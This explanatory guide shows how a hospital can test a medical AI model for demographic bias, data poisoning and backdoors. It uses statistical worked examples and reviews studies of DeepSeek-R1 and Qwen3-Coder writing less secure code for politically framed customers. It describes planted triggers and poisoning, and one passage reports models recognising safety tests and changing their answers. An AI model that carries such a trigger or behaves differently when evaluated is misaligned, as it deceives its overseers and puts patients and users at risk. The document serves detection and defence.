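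Other studies disagree about how common such gaps are. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* also varied race and sex in emergency cases and reported significant differences in many of the models. On its urgency scale, where a lower score means higher priority, Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black men an average of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10, while Llama 3.1 70B gave both groups 2.47.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found much less bias. They ran 24 configurations of 17 models on six acute pain cases they had drafted and 50 that clinicians had written. They either stated the patient's race and sex or conveyed them only through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

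This doesn't show that current models are free of bias. The models answered one prompt in a fixed format, and in an earlier part of the study, with four models, the team couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. One configuration gave the white male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%. Differences this large could easily hide a framing gap if the hospital compared two models' answers directly, so it should calculate each model's gap first and then compare the gaps.

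### Changed answers and one-sided changes

Some of the bias reported in published studies may be general sensitivity to wording. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that adding a demographic detail changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would have changed after a harmless edit.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 exam-style medical cases changed 14.9% of the answers, while rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing. Once they allowed for the effect of harmless edits, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

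Models can change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who reran identical prompts on six models and found that the chosen action changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes switching off random sampling to avoid this. That removes most random variation, but a model may still be sensitive to any added phrase, regardless of what the phrase says about the patient.

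The hospital's result is stronger than a count of changed answers because the changes went mostly one way. Changing the name changed whether the model passed on 90 of 1,000 tasks. That total would mean little if harmless edits did the same on 85 tasks. But harmless edits should cause failures about equally often in each direction, and the 90 split 60 to 30 against the Polish names. Yang and colleagues also found a one-sided effect in an ordinary model, which showed clear gender bias when classifying people's occupations from short biographies, even after they allowed for the effect of harmless edits.

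### Comparing the two models' gaps

The hospital now gives the same 1,000 pairs to the base model, one of its two reference models.

| | Medical model | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails only with the Polish name (A) | 60 | 45 |
| Fails only with the English name (B) | 30 | 32 |
| Framing gap | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| McNemar's test | p ≈ 0.002 | p ≈ 0.14 |

The medical model's gap is significant and the base model's isn't, but this doesn't show that the fine-tuning, or someone who tampered with it, created the bias. Neither test compares the models, and two similar gaps can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

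The hospital has to test the difference between the gaps, which is 1.7 points. If a model fails b pairs only under A and c pairs only under B, out of n pairs in total:

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This gives 0.94 points for the medical model and 0.88 for the base model. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.94² + 0.88²) ≈ 1.3 points

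So z = 1.7/1.3, or about 1.3, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 19% of the time. The hospital has good evidence that the medical model is worse with Polish names, but little evidence that it is more biased than the base model.

That does not show that the two models are equally biased. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 4.2 points, so the fine-tuning could have added a substantial bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7 points, the hospital would need about 4,500 pairs.

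The models' results probably aren't independent, since both answered the same tasks. A long name that confuses one may well confuse the other. To allow for this, the hospital can take the medical model's result under A minus its result under B for each task, and subtract the same figure for the base model. It then calculates the average and standard error of these numbers. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points and z would rise to about 1.9, still just short of the usual threshold.

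### What a shared bias hides

Subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes any bias the two models share. If both models failed 10 percentage points more often with Polish names, the difference would be zero and the medical model would look normal for its kind, but patients with Polish names would still get bad answers much more often.

The shared bias could come from poisoning before the fine-tuning, so the hospital should also run the pairs on its unrelated reference model. If that model has the same fault, the hospital can still detect the harm from the medical model's own gap, because clinicians decided on the right answers in advance.

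A difference can also come from a fault in the reference model. If the base model did worse with English names and the fine-tuning corrected this, the medical model would have no gap but would still differ from its reference. The hospital should report each model's gap as well as the difference between them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet

A framing gap in model-written code attracted wide attention in November 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details about a customer affect the safety of a model's code. The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results.

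The team wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. They paired each task with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version included the phrase "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", while others mentioned a healthcare provider, the Islamic State or no customer. The team sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to each model five times, which produced 30,250 responses per model.

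Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its scores, a person also scored 85 randomly chosen responses. The model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. Because the sample was small, the accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

A scorer that makes mistakes equally often under every framing will usually make a real gap look smaller. A bigger concern is a scorer that marks code more harshly because its comments mention "Tibet". CrowdStrike doesn't mention removing such clues.

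With no added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Bushell-Embling (2025), in *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*, gives the rates for three comparison models:

- 16% for a Western reasoning model with 120 billion parameters;
- 43% for a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's responses;
- 51% for a Western non-reasoning model with 70 billion parameters.

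When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet", R1's rate rose from 19% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike says the smaller R1 model often showed more extreme biases, so the association may have passed from one model to the other through the training responses. CrowdStrike doesn't give the Western models' rates with the added details, so a reader can't compare their framing gaps with R1's.

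#### How strong the evidence is

With 50 tasks and five repeats, each configuration produced 250 responses. If the two rates rest on 250 independent responses each, the standard error of their difference is:

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 3.75 points

This gives z = 8.2/3.75, or about 2.2, and a p-value of about 0.03. That would be moderate evidence on its own, but the team could compare 120 configurations with the baseline, and three or four of them would differ by this much by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons would require a z of about 3.5.

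The calculation is approximate. Five answers to the same task aren't fully independent, so the 250 responses may provide less information than 250 independent ones would. But the team used the same tasks under both framings, so a paired analysis could detect a smaller effect.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports a security scan of 16,117 pieces of code that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote for users with different stated identities. The scanner found 48 problems for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for each of the others, with no systematic pattern. If each identity received a similar number of answers, the highest problem rate was 48% above the neutral one. So a relative increase as large as CrowdStrike's can appear in a model with no clear bias, at least when the tester picks the most extreme of many framings. Nearly all of these problems were minor, though, so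 the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Besides the Tibet figure, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for several related details, including mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, although it publishes no p-values. A consistent pattern across related subjects is better evidence than the largest single result.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe security flaws. In one example, anyone could open the administrators' page. The same request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. The Uyghur prompt combined many details that the team already knew to be effective at producing flawed code, so the test can't show how R1 responds to a typical request.

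#### CrowdStrike's explanation

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow purpose has unintended effects on other behaviour. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content, and the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. Those associations could have made its code worse. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

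The effect on R1's refusals was much stronger. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas the Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then refused in a single sentence. It is quite plausible that the developer intended these refusals, because Chinese rules restrict what AI services may say about such subjects. A single word in a prompt may therefore trigger both a refusal that the developer intended and insecure code that it did not intend.

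### Qwen3-Coder and American customers

*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 21 October 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The primary study is *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). Luria's company, Hirundo, repairs models for other organisations and has released its own modified version of Qwen3-Coder, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

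Hirundo repeatedly asked the 30-billion-parameter version of the model to build the same web service, on which users could register, log in and store private text, changing only the phrase in the system prompt that described the customer. It then attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted the app as hackable if at least one attack worked. This is a stronger measure than another language model's opinion, because a successful attack shows that somebody could exploit the flaw.

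*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the absolute rates behind Luria's percentages.

| Fault | Customer | Comparison | Apps in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackable | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% | 190 and 190 |
| Any user can read everyone's private text | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral customer: about a third | 190 and 380 |
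| Hackable despite an instruction to write secure code | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral customer: 59% | 70 and 140 |

The reported 19% is therefore a relative increase, and the absolute difference is 11 percentage points. The model wrote hackable apps more than half the time even for the Chinese contractor.

The Chinese contractor is a good control because it differs from the American one only in nationality. The neutral prompts named either no customer or a local football fan club. A fan club differs from a Hong Kong democracy group in much more than politics, so prompts naming a democracy group in another country would also have been useful.

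Luria reports that all three gaps are statistically significant. If all the apps count, a simple calculation gives a z of about 2.3 for the first gap and 2.2 for the third, with p-values of about 0.025. Each would be significant as a single planned comparison, but not after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. Selecting the most promising task and then testing it on new data is reasonable, as with the hospital's two-stage test, but if the main results include any data from the trial, they will exaggerate the gap. Even with entirely new data, the results cover only one model on one task, and the American and Hong Kong customers were deliberately extreme examples.

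#### The modified model

Hirundo then trained the model further to try to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the experiment. None of the three gaps was significant in the modified model. Luria says this proves the vulnerability is in the weights.

The location is unsurprising. Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt, so the model's response to the prompt had to come from its weights. The evidence for the more interesting claim, that political alignment causes the gap, is weaker. A significant gap in the original model and a non-significant gap in the modified one don't establish that the gap shrank, for the same reason that the hospital can't compare its models by comparing p-values. Hirundo would need to test the change in the gap directly. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly worse code for the American contractor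 than for a neutral customer.

Luria's article calls earlier findings about Chinese models "early evidence of backdoors", but Luria acknowledges in the appendix that the experiment can't show whether anyone planted the gap deliberately. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports finding no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team as of 1 November 2026.

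#### An earlier test of the same model

The closest thing to independent support is *What's in America's Code?*, published earlier in 2026 by the American defence contractor Booz Allen. It compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 on eight coding tasks. When the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same, and Claude's did not rise.

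Booz Allen's result points in the same direction as Hirundo's, but it isn't a replication, because the tasks and scoring were different. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination would have seven or eight scored results. With so few, a few bad programs could produce a very large percentage increase.

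Booz Allen found exploitable flaws but says the models did not generate backdoors in the code. Whether a backdoor in the model's weights made the code worse is a separate question.

### Evidence that would favour tampering

A framing gap raises the probability of tampering only if tampered models show such gaps more often than ordinary ones do. Suppose that 1 in 100 models like the hospital's contains poisoning, that 90% of poisoned models would show a 3-point gap on this test, and that 30% of ordinary models would too. These figures are invented, but they show how little the gap contributes. After finding one, the hospital should put the probability of poisoning at:

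(0.01 × 0.9)/(0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3%

The hospital needs a finding that would be rare in an ordinary model. If half of poisoned models showed an unusual pattern and only 1 in 500 ordinary models did, finding that pattern would raise the probability that the model was poisoned from 1% to about 72%. Four kinds of evidence could have this effect.

| Evidence | How the hospital can look for it | Innocent explanation that remains |
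| --- | --- | --- |
| A sharp and narrow effect | Write new pairs on the suspicious subject, then vary the name and the subject separately | An unusual cluster of genuine training examples |
| Absence from the base model | Run the same pairs on the base model | A mistake in the fine-tuning data |
| A consistent harmful output | Count how often the same wrong answer appears | One incorrect document, copied many times |
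| Matching training data | Ask the developer to search for the link | Careless collection of data |

#### Narrowing down the gap

Suppose the medical model recommends the same antibiotic to patients taking warfarin in 35 of its 60 failures with Polish names, even though the two drugs interact dangerously. The hospital writes 200 new pairs about warfarin and antibiotics. The medical model fails 58 of them only with the Polish name and 4 only with the English one. The base model's counts are 9 and 7.

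The framing gaps are now 27 points and 1 point. Chance can't reasonably explain the 26-point difference, which has a standard error of about 4. When the pairs are about the right subject, a fifth as many as before are enough for a clear result.

The hospital can then find the limits of the effect by trying Czech, Slovak and Lithuanian names, the words "a Polish patient" with no name, and other drug combinations. A small gap across many foreign names and subjects looks like ordinary bias. If the model gives the dangerous answer to most warfarin questions with a Polish name and almost never otherwise, a planted link becomes much more plausible. ToxScreen's backdoor about Elon Musk had a similarly sharp effect.

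However, a model may have been tampered with even if its bias has no sharp boundary. The ToxScreen backdoor about Joe Biden also responded to other presidents, and an attacker who wanted to avoid attention could plant a weak bias.

#### Tracing the cause

The base model answers normally, so the warfarin error arose after the medical developer took over the model. The cause could be the developer's fine-tuning, a later edit or a bad conversion to lower precision. The hospital should rerun some of the pairs on the full-precision files before it accuses anyone.

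Repetition of one harmful answer is stronger evidence of tampering than a high error rate. A model that is only weak with unfamiliar names should make varied mistakes. If the model recommends the same dangerous antibiotic in 50 of the 58 failures, it probably learned that answer from some of its training examples. Tampering is even more likely if the error benefits somebody, such as the manufacturer of an expensive product. But a misprinted leaflet, copied into the training data several hundred times, could have the same effect.

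The training data would be the best evidence. The hospital can't see it, but can send the developer its prompts and ask it to search the data for Polish names close to mentions of the antibiotic and warfarin. The developer should search for that combination rather than for a large block of suspicious text, since a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. If the developer refuses, the hospital can still look for memorised examples in training text that the model reproduces.

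Suppose the search finds that one contractor added 240 nearly identical patient notes on the same day, all recommending the antibiotic. Poisoning is then the most likely explanation, although the contractor may have duplicated a faulty template by accident. If the notes came from a real clinic over several years, bad prescribing there is more likely. A search that finds nothing is less informative, because training text can pass on a bias even after someone removes every mention of the targeted group, as Cho and colleagues showed.

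By these standards, the two coding cases provide only limited evidence of tampering. DeepSeek-R1's 8-point rise and Qwen3-Coder's 11-point rise are not sharp changes like the one ToxScreen's backdoor about Musk produced. The flaws took various forms, and neither CrowdStrike nor Hirundo reports testing the base model or finding training examples that link a customer to insecure code. Hirundo's comparison with the Chinese contractor suggests that nationality mattered on that task, but political training by the developer, uneven training text or deliberate sabotage could each produce a gap of that size.

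## Deciding whether to accept the model, and when to test again

The hospital should reject the medical model for advising clinicians on drugs, even if nobody has worked out what caused the warfarin error. A warfarin patient who follows the model's advice on antibiotics could bleed badly, whether the error came from a saboteur or a misprinted leaflet.

The cause of an error affects what the hospital does next. If carelessly prepared data produced the error, the developer can correct the data and submit a new version of the model for testing. If somebody planted it, the tests may have missed other planted errors, and the hospital should be wary of anything else from the same source.

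### Matching the decision to the result

Most results are less clear-cut. The hospital can accept the model, accept it for limited use, investigate further or reject it. Limited use might mean that the model summarises notes but gives no drug advice, or that a pharmacist checks every answer. An investigation should have a deadline and a specific question, and nobody should use the model on real patients in the meantime.

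| Result | Likely causes | Next step | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A low score that disappears when the settings match the developer's | Prompt format, output limit or serving program | Correct the staff set-up and test it again | Accept if the staff set-up also passes |
| A low score that persists | An overstated claim, the wrong files, a bad conversion or poisoning | Check the hashes and ask the developer for its result on each question | Reject if the score is below the hospital's own mark; otherwise investigate |
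| One reproducible odd response | Memorised text, an input that confuses most models, or a trigger | Shorten the input, try similar ones and run them on the reference models | Investigate; reject if the response is dangerous and staff or outsiders could set it off |
| A framing gap shared with the reference model | Bias in common training text, or poisoning before the fine-tuning | Run an unrelated model and judge the harm from the gap itself | Accept, limit or reject according to the harm |
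| A framing gap found only in the new model | Fine-tuning data, a bad conversion or tampering | Test the difference between the gaps, then write narrower pairs | Investigate; reject if the errors are dangerous |
| No fault found | A clean model, or a backdoor that the tests missed | Record what the tests covered | Accept, with limits suited to the use |

The hospital should not average the tests into one grade. A high benchmark score doesn't make up for a dangerous answer about warfarin.

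### How much one result changes the chance of poisoning

Suppose that 1% of models like this one contain poisoning, and that a test flags half of the poisoned models and 5% of the clean ones. If the hospital could test 10,000 such models, it would expect these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

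Of the 545 flagged models, 50 are poisoned, so a flag raises the chance of poisoning from 1% to about 9%. A pass lowers it to 50 in 9,455, or about 0.5%. Most flagged models are clean because clean models far outnumber poisoned ones.

These figures are invented, but the result of any such calculation depends on both the starting chance that the model is poisoned and the test's detection rate. If the test caught only 10% of poisoned models, a pass would lower the chance from 1% to just 0.95%. If the model came from an anonymous account and the hospital put the starting chance at 10%, the original test would raise the chance to 53% after a flag and lower it to 5.5% after a pass. Even after passing, the anonymous model would be more likely to be poisoned than the first model was before any test.

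### Why three passes are weaker than they look

If the hospital's three tests all had these error rates and were independent, three passes would lower the estimated chance that the model was poisoned from 1% to about 0.15%. Flags on two tests would raise it from 1% to about 50%. But the tests are not independent, because one cause can affect several results.

An attacker who carefully preserves a model's normal behaviour may get it through all three tests. Suppose half of the poisoned models are crude enough for every test to flag, and the other half pass every test. Running all three tests then catches no more poisoned models than running one. A model that passes all three would have about a 0.6% chance of being poisoned, slightly higher than after one pass, because three tests also flag more of the clean models.

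A single fault can also cause false alarms on both tests. For example, a broken chat template can lower a benchmark score and cause strange answers to probes. Suppose such faults cause both tests to flag the same 4% of clean models, which accounts for most of each test's 5% false-alarm rate. Flags on both tests would then raise the chance of poisoning to only about 6%, less than the 9% after one flag, because shared faults would be the most common reason for two flags. The hospital should therefore rule out set-up faults before it counts two flags as separate evidence.

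A shared scoring program or reference model can also introduce the same mistake into several tests. The hospital can measure how often its tests give the same result when it tries them on the ToxScreen models and their clean controls.

### How much risk is acceptable

A 9% chance of poisoning may be tolerable for one use and far too high for another. Let p be the chance of poisoning, B the benefit of using a clean model and H the harm from using a poisoned one. Using the model is worthwhile on average if:

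(1 − p) × B > p × H, which means p < B/(B + H)

If the harm would be 50 times the benefit, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. The hospital could accept the model after a pass (0.5%) but not after a flag (9%). If having a pharmacist check every answer reduces the harm to five times the benefit, the limit rises to 1/6, or about 17%. Limited use may then be reasonable even after a flag.

The hospital can't measure B and H precisely, and an average is a poor guide if the worst outcome is a patient's death. The formula also doesn't excuse a fault the hospital has already found. It applies only once the model has proved good enough for the work.

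### The hospital's record

The University of Oxford advises users to pause approval unless they have saved the results of structured tests that reflect real use. They also need a named owner, a documented version and a review date. The hospital can fit the main facts on one page and attach the full answers.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Medical model, 8 billion parameters, commit 7c1e90, 16-bit weights; file hashes attached |
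| Set-up | Hospital server; serving program, chat template and generation settings attached |
| Proposed use | Answering clinicians' questions and summarising patient notes |
| Reference models | The base model and one unrelated model |
| Reported score | 1,000 benchmark questions: 81.5% (95% interval 79.1–83.9%). Developer's figure 84%, pass mark 80.8%. **Pass** |
| Hospital's own tasks | 300 questions: 82% (78–86%), pass mark 80%. **Pass**, but true accuracy could be below the mark |
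| Children's doses | 60 questions, no errors. True error rate could be up to 5% |
| Unusual inputs | 2,000 probes on 10 tasks (20,000 answers); 23 suspicious probes rerun on 50 new tasks each. No trigger confirmed |
| Paired prompts | 1,000 pairs, three answers per prompt (6,000 answers). Failures: 16% with Polish names, 13% with English names |
| Follow-up on warfarin | 200 new pairs (1,200 answers). Framing gap 27 points; base model's gap 1 point. **Fail** |
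| Decision | Reject this version for all clinical use |
| Remaining risk | Cause unknown. The developer's other models may have the same fault. Triggers of two or more tokens are almost untested |
| Owner and next step | Chief pharmacist, 5 December 2026. Ask the developer to search its training data; test any corrected version in full |

The hospital considered keeping the model for summaries but decided against it, because clinicians act on the drug lists in summaries and because a model with one unexplained fault may have others.

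Without the warfarin fault, the hospital might have accepted the model for limited use, with a pharmacist checking any advice about drugs. The entry on remaining risk would then matter more, because staff would use it to see which dangers the tests had not ruled out.

### When to test again

An approval covers one model in one set-up for one use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which published the eight agencies' guidance, recommends a registry of the exact versions that an organisation has tested and approved. The hospital should retest after any of these changes:

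| Change | What to run |
| --- | --- |
| New weights | All three tests, even if the developer calls the update minor |
| Fine-tuning, including the hospital's own | All three tests, with the previous version as an extra reference model |
| Compression | The benchmark, refusals, dangerous tasks and paired prompts, then a new sweep of probes |
| A new host | A comparison of answers with a trusted copy, then all three tests through the new host |
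| A new use | New questions, probes and pairs drawn from that work |

A new use is easy to overlook as a reason to test again because the model itself hasn't changed. For example, if the hospital lets an approved model read referral letters, the fact that the model passed every earlier test is weaker evidence that it will handle the new task well.

A hosted model also needs regular checks, since the provider can change it without notice. The hospital could send a fixed set of 100 prompts every week and run the full tests if the answers shift. Downloaded files don't need weekly checks, but the hospital should test them again when researchers publish a relevant new trigger or a better method. It should also update the expected answers when clinical guidelines change.

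Retesting is little use if the hospital can't stop using a model that fails. The University of Oxford advises users to prepare a rollback plan before a model goes live. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The company could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. The hospital should therefore keep its previous system available and avoid building other software around one model.

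### Tying the results to the exact files

A test report can easily become separated from the model it describes. Someone may replace the weights but keep the report, or post a different model under the same name. In a proposal from March 2026, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, describe a way to prevent this:

1. The developer records claims about how it trained the model, such as the versions of its data and code, and about the release, such as the file format, malware scans and a summary of tests.
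2. It attaches the claims to a hash of the model's contents and signs them.
3. Before the model enters a trusted system, the recipient's software checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the files.
4. The software also scans the files and enforces safe loading, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and keeps a record of the decision.

If the files change, the old test results no longer apply. In one worked example, a model arrives without a signing identity and in a format that can run code. The software quarantines it until someone supplies the missing evidence or repackages the files.

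The hospital could sign its own test record in the same way. The hash would then reveal new weights, fine-tuning or compression, because each changes the files. Staff would still have to report a new use, or a move to a host that runs the same files with different settings, because neither changes the hash. A customer of a hosted model usually can't check the hash.

A valid signature doesn't show that the tests were good or that the signer was honest. A developer can also sign an accurate report about a poisoned model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need task-specific checks. They describe a planned evaluation but report no results, so it is unclear how much the system would slow approvals or how often it would quarantine harmless models.

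### Behavioural tests, provenance and limits on use

People disagree about how much weight to give behavioural tests relative to a model's provenance, meaning its documented origin and history. The University of Oxford has a rule against using untraceable models, however well they perform. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, goes further and wants Congress to ban Chinese models from critical infrastructure and government devices.

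The best argument for putting provenance first is that tests can miss a secret trigger, while a model's history shows who could have planted one. But even a well-documented model may have been trained on poisoned web pages without its developer knowing. The hospital also can't learn from provenance whether the model gets children's doses right.

Another reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone is that some models can behave differently when tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could recognise safety evaluations and change their answers. Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for this awareness. The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic notes and ordinary questions, and can keep checking a sample of answers once staff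 start using the model.

Limits on use work even if nobody finds the trigger. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a model only the permissions it needs, restricting its access to files and the network, and keeping central logs. These limits help most when the model can act, for example by sending messages or changing records. They do little about a wrong dose in a written answer, which only a pharmacist or another independent check would stop.

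In the calculation above, provenance affects the initial estimate of how likely poisoning is, tests revise that estimate, and limits reduce the harm poisoning could do. Good provenance or tight limits can therefore justify a shorter search for triggers, but tests of whether the model does its job are still needed. Against a secret trigger, limits should probably count for more than another thousand probes.

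### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its fifth finding is that these models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says the report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This description fits the CrowdStrike and Hirundo experiments. The finding supports the claim that standard benchmarks can miss a serious fault. But the researchers found these differences by testing behaviour, so the evidence supports using paired prompts more than it supports giving up on tests.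 It doesn't establish that anyone planted the faults.

The report also cites a Chinese model whose refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after someone spent an estimated $4,400 removing its safeguards. A recipient could detect a change that large with a short refusal test.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees caution American companies against building Chinese models into their products. The formal recommendations, mainly for the US government, include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The measure most useful to buyers is an "AI bill of materials", which would identify the models inside a product and where they came from. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model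 on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is a political document. Both chairmen are Republicans, and they use it to argue for a national programme to develop American open-weight models. The accompanying press release has the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The report's claims about security may still be right, but a recipient should judge them on the experiments behind them.

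Tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation support judging models more case by case. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models, but seemed potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and to hijacking by hostile text than other Chinese open-weight models. A rule based only on country of origin would miss such differences. However, these results provide little evidence about secret triggers, so they don't resolve the committees' concern about hidden faults.

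The committees themselves took a milder position in July. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledge that companies may choose Chinese models for their lower cost and greater flexibility. They call for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", which does not rule out accepting a model for limited use.
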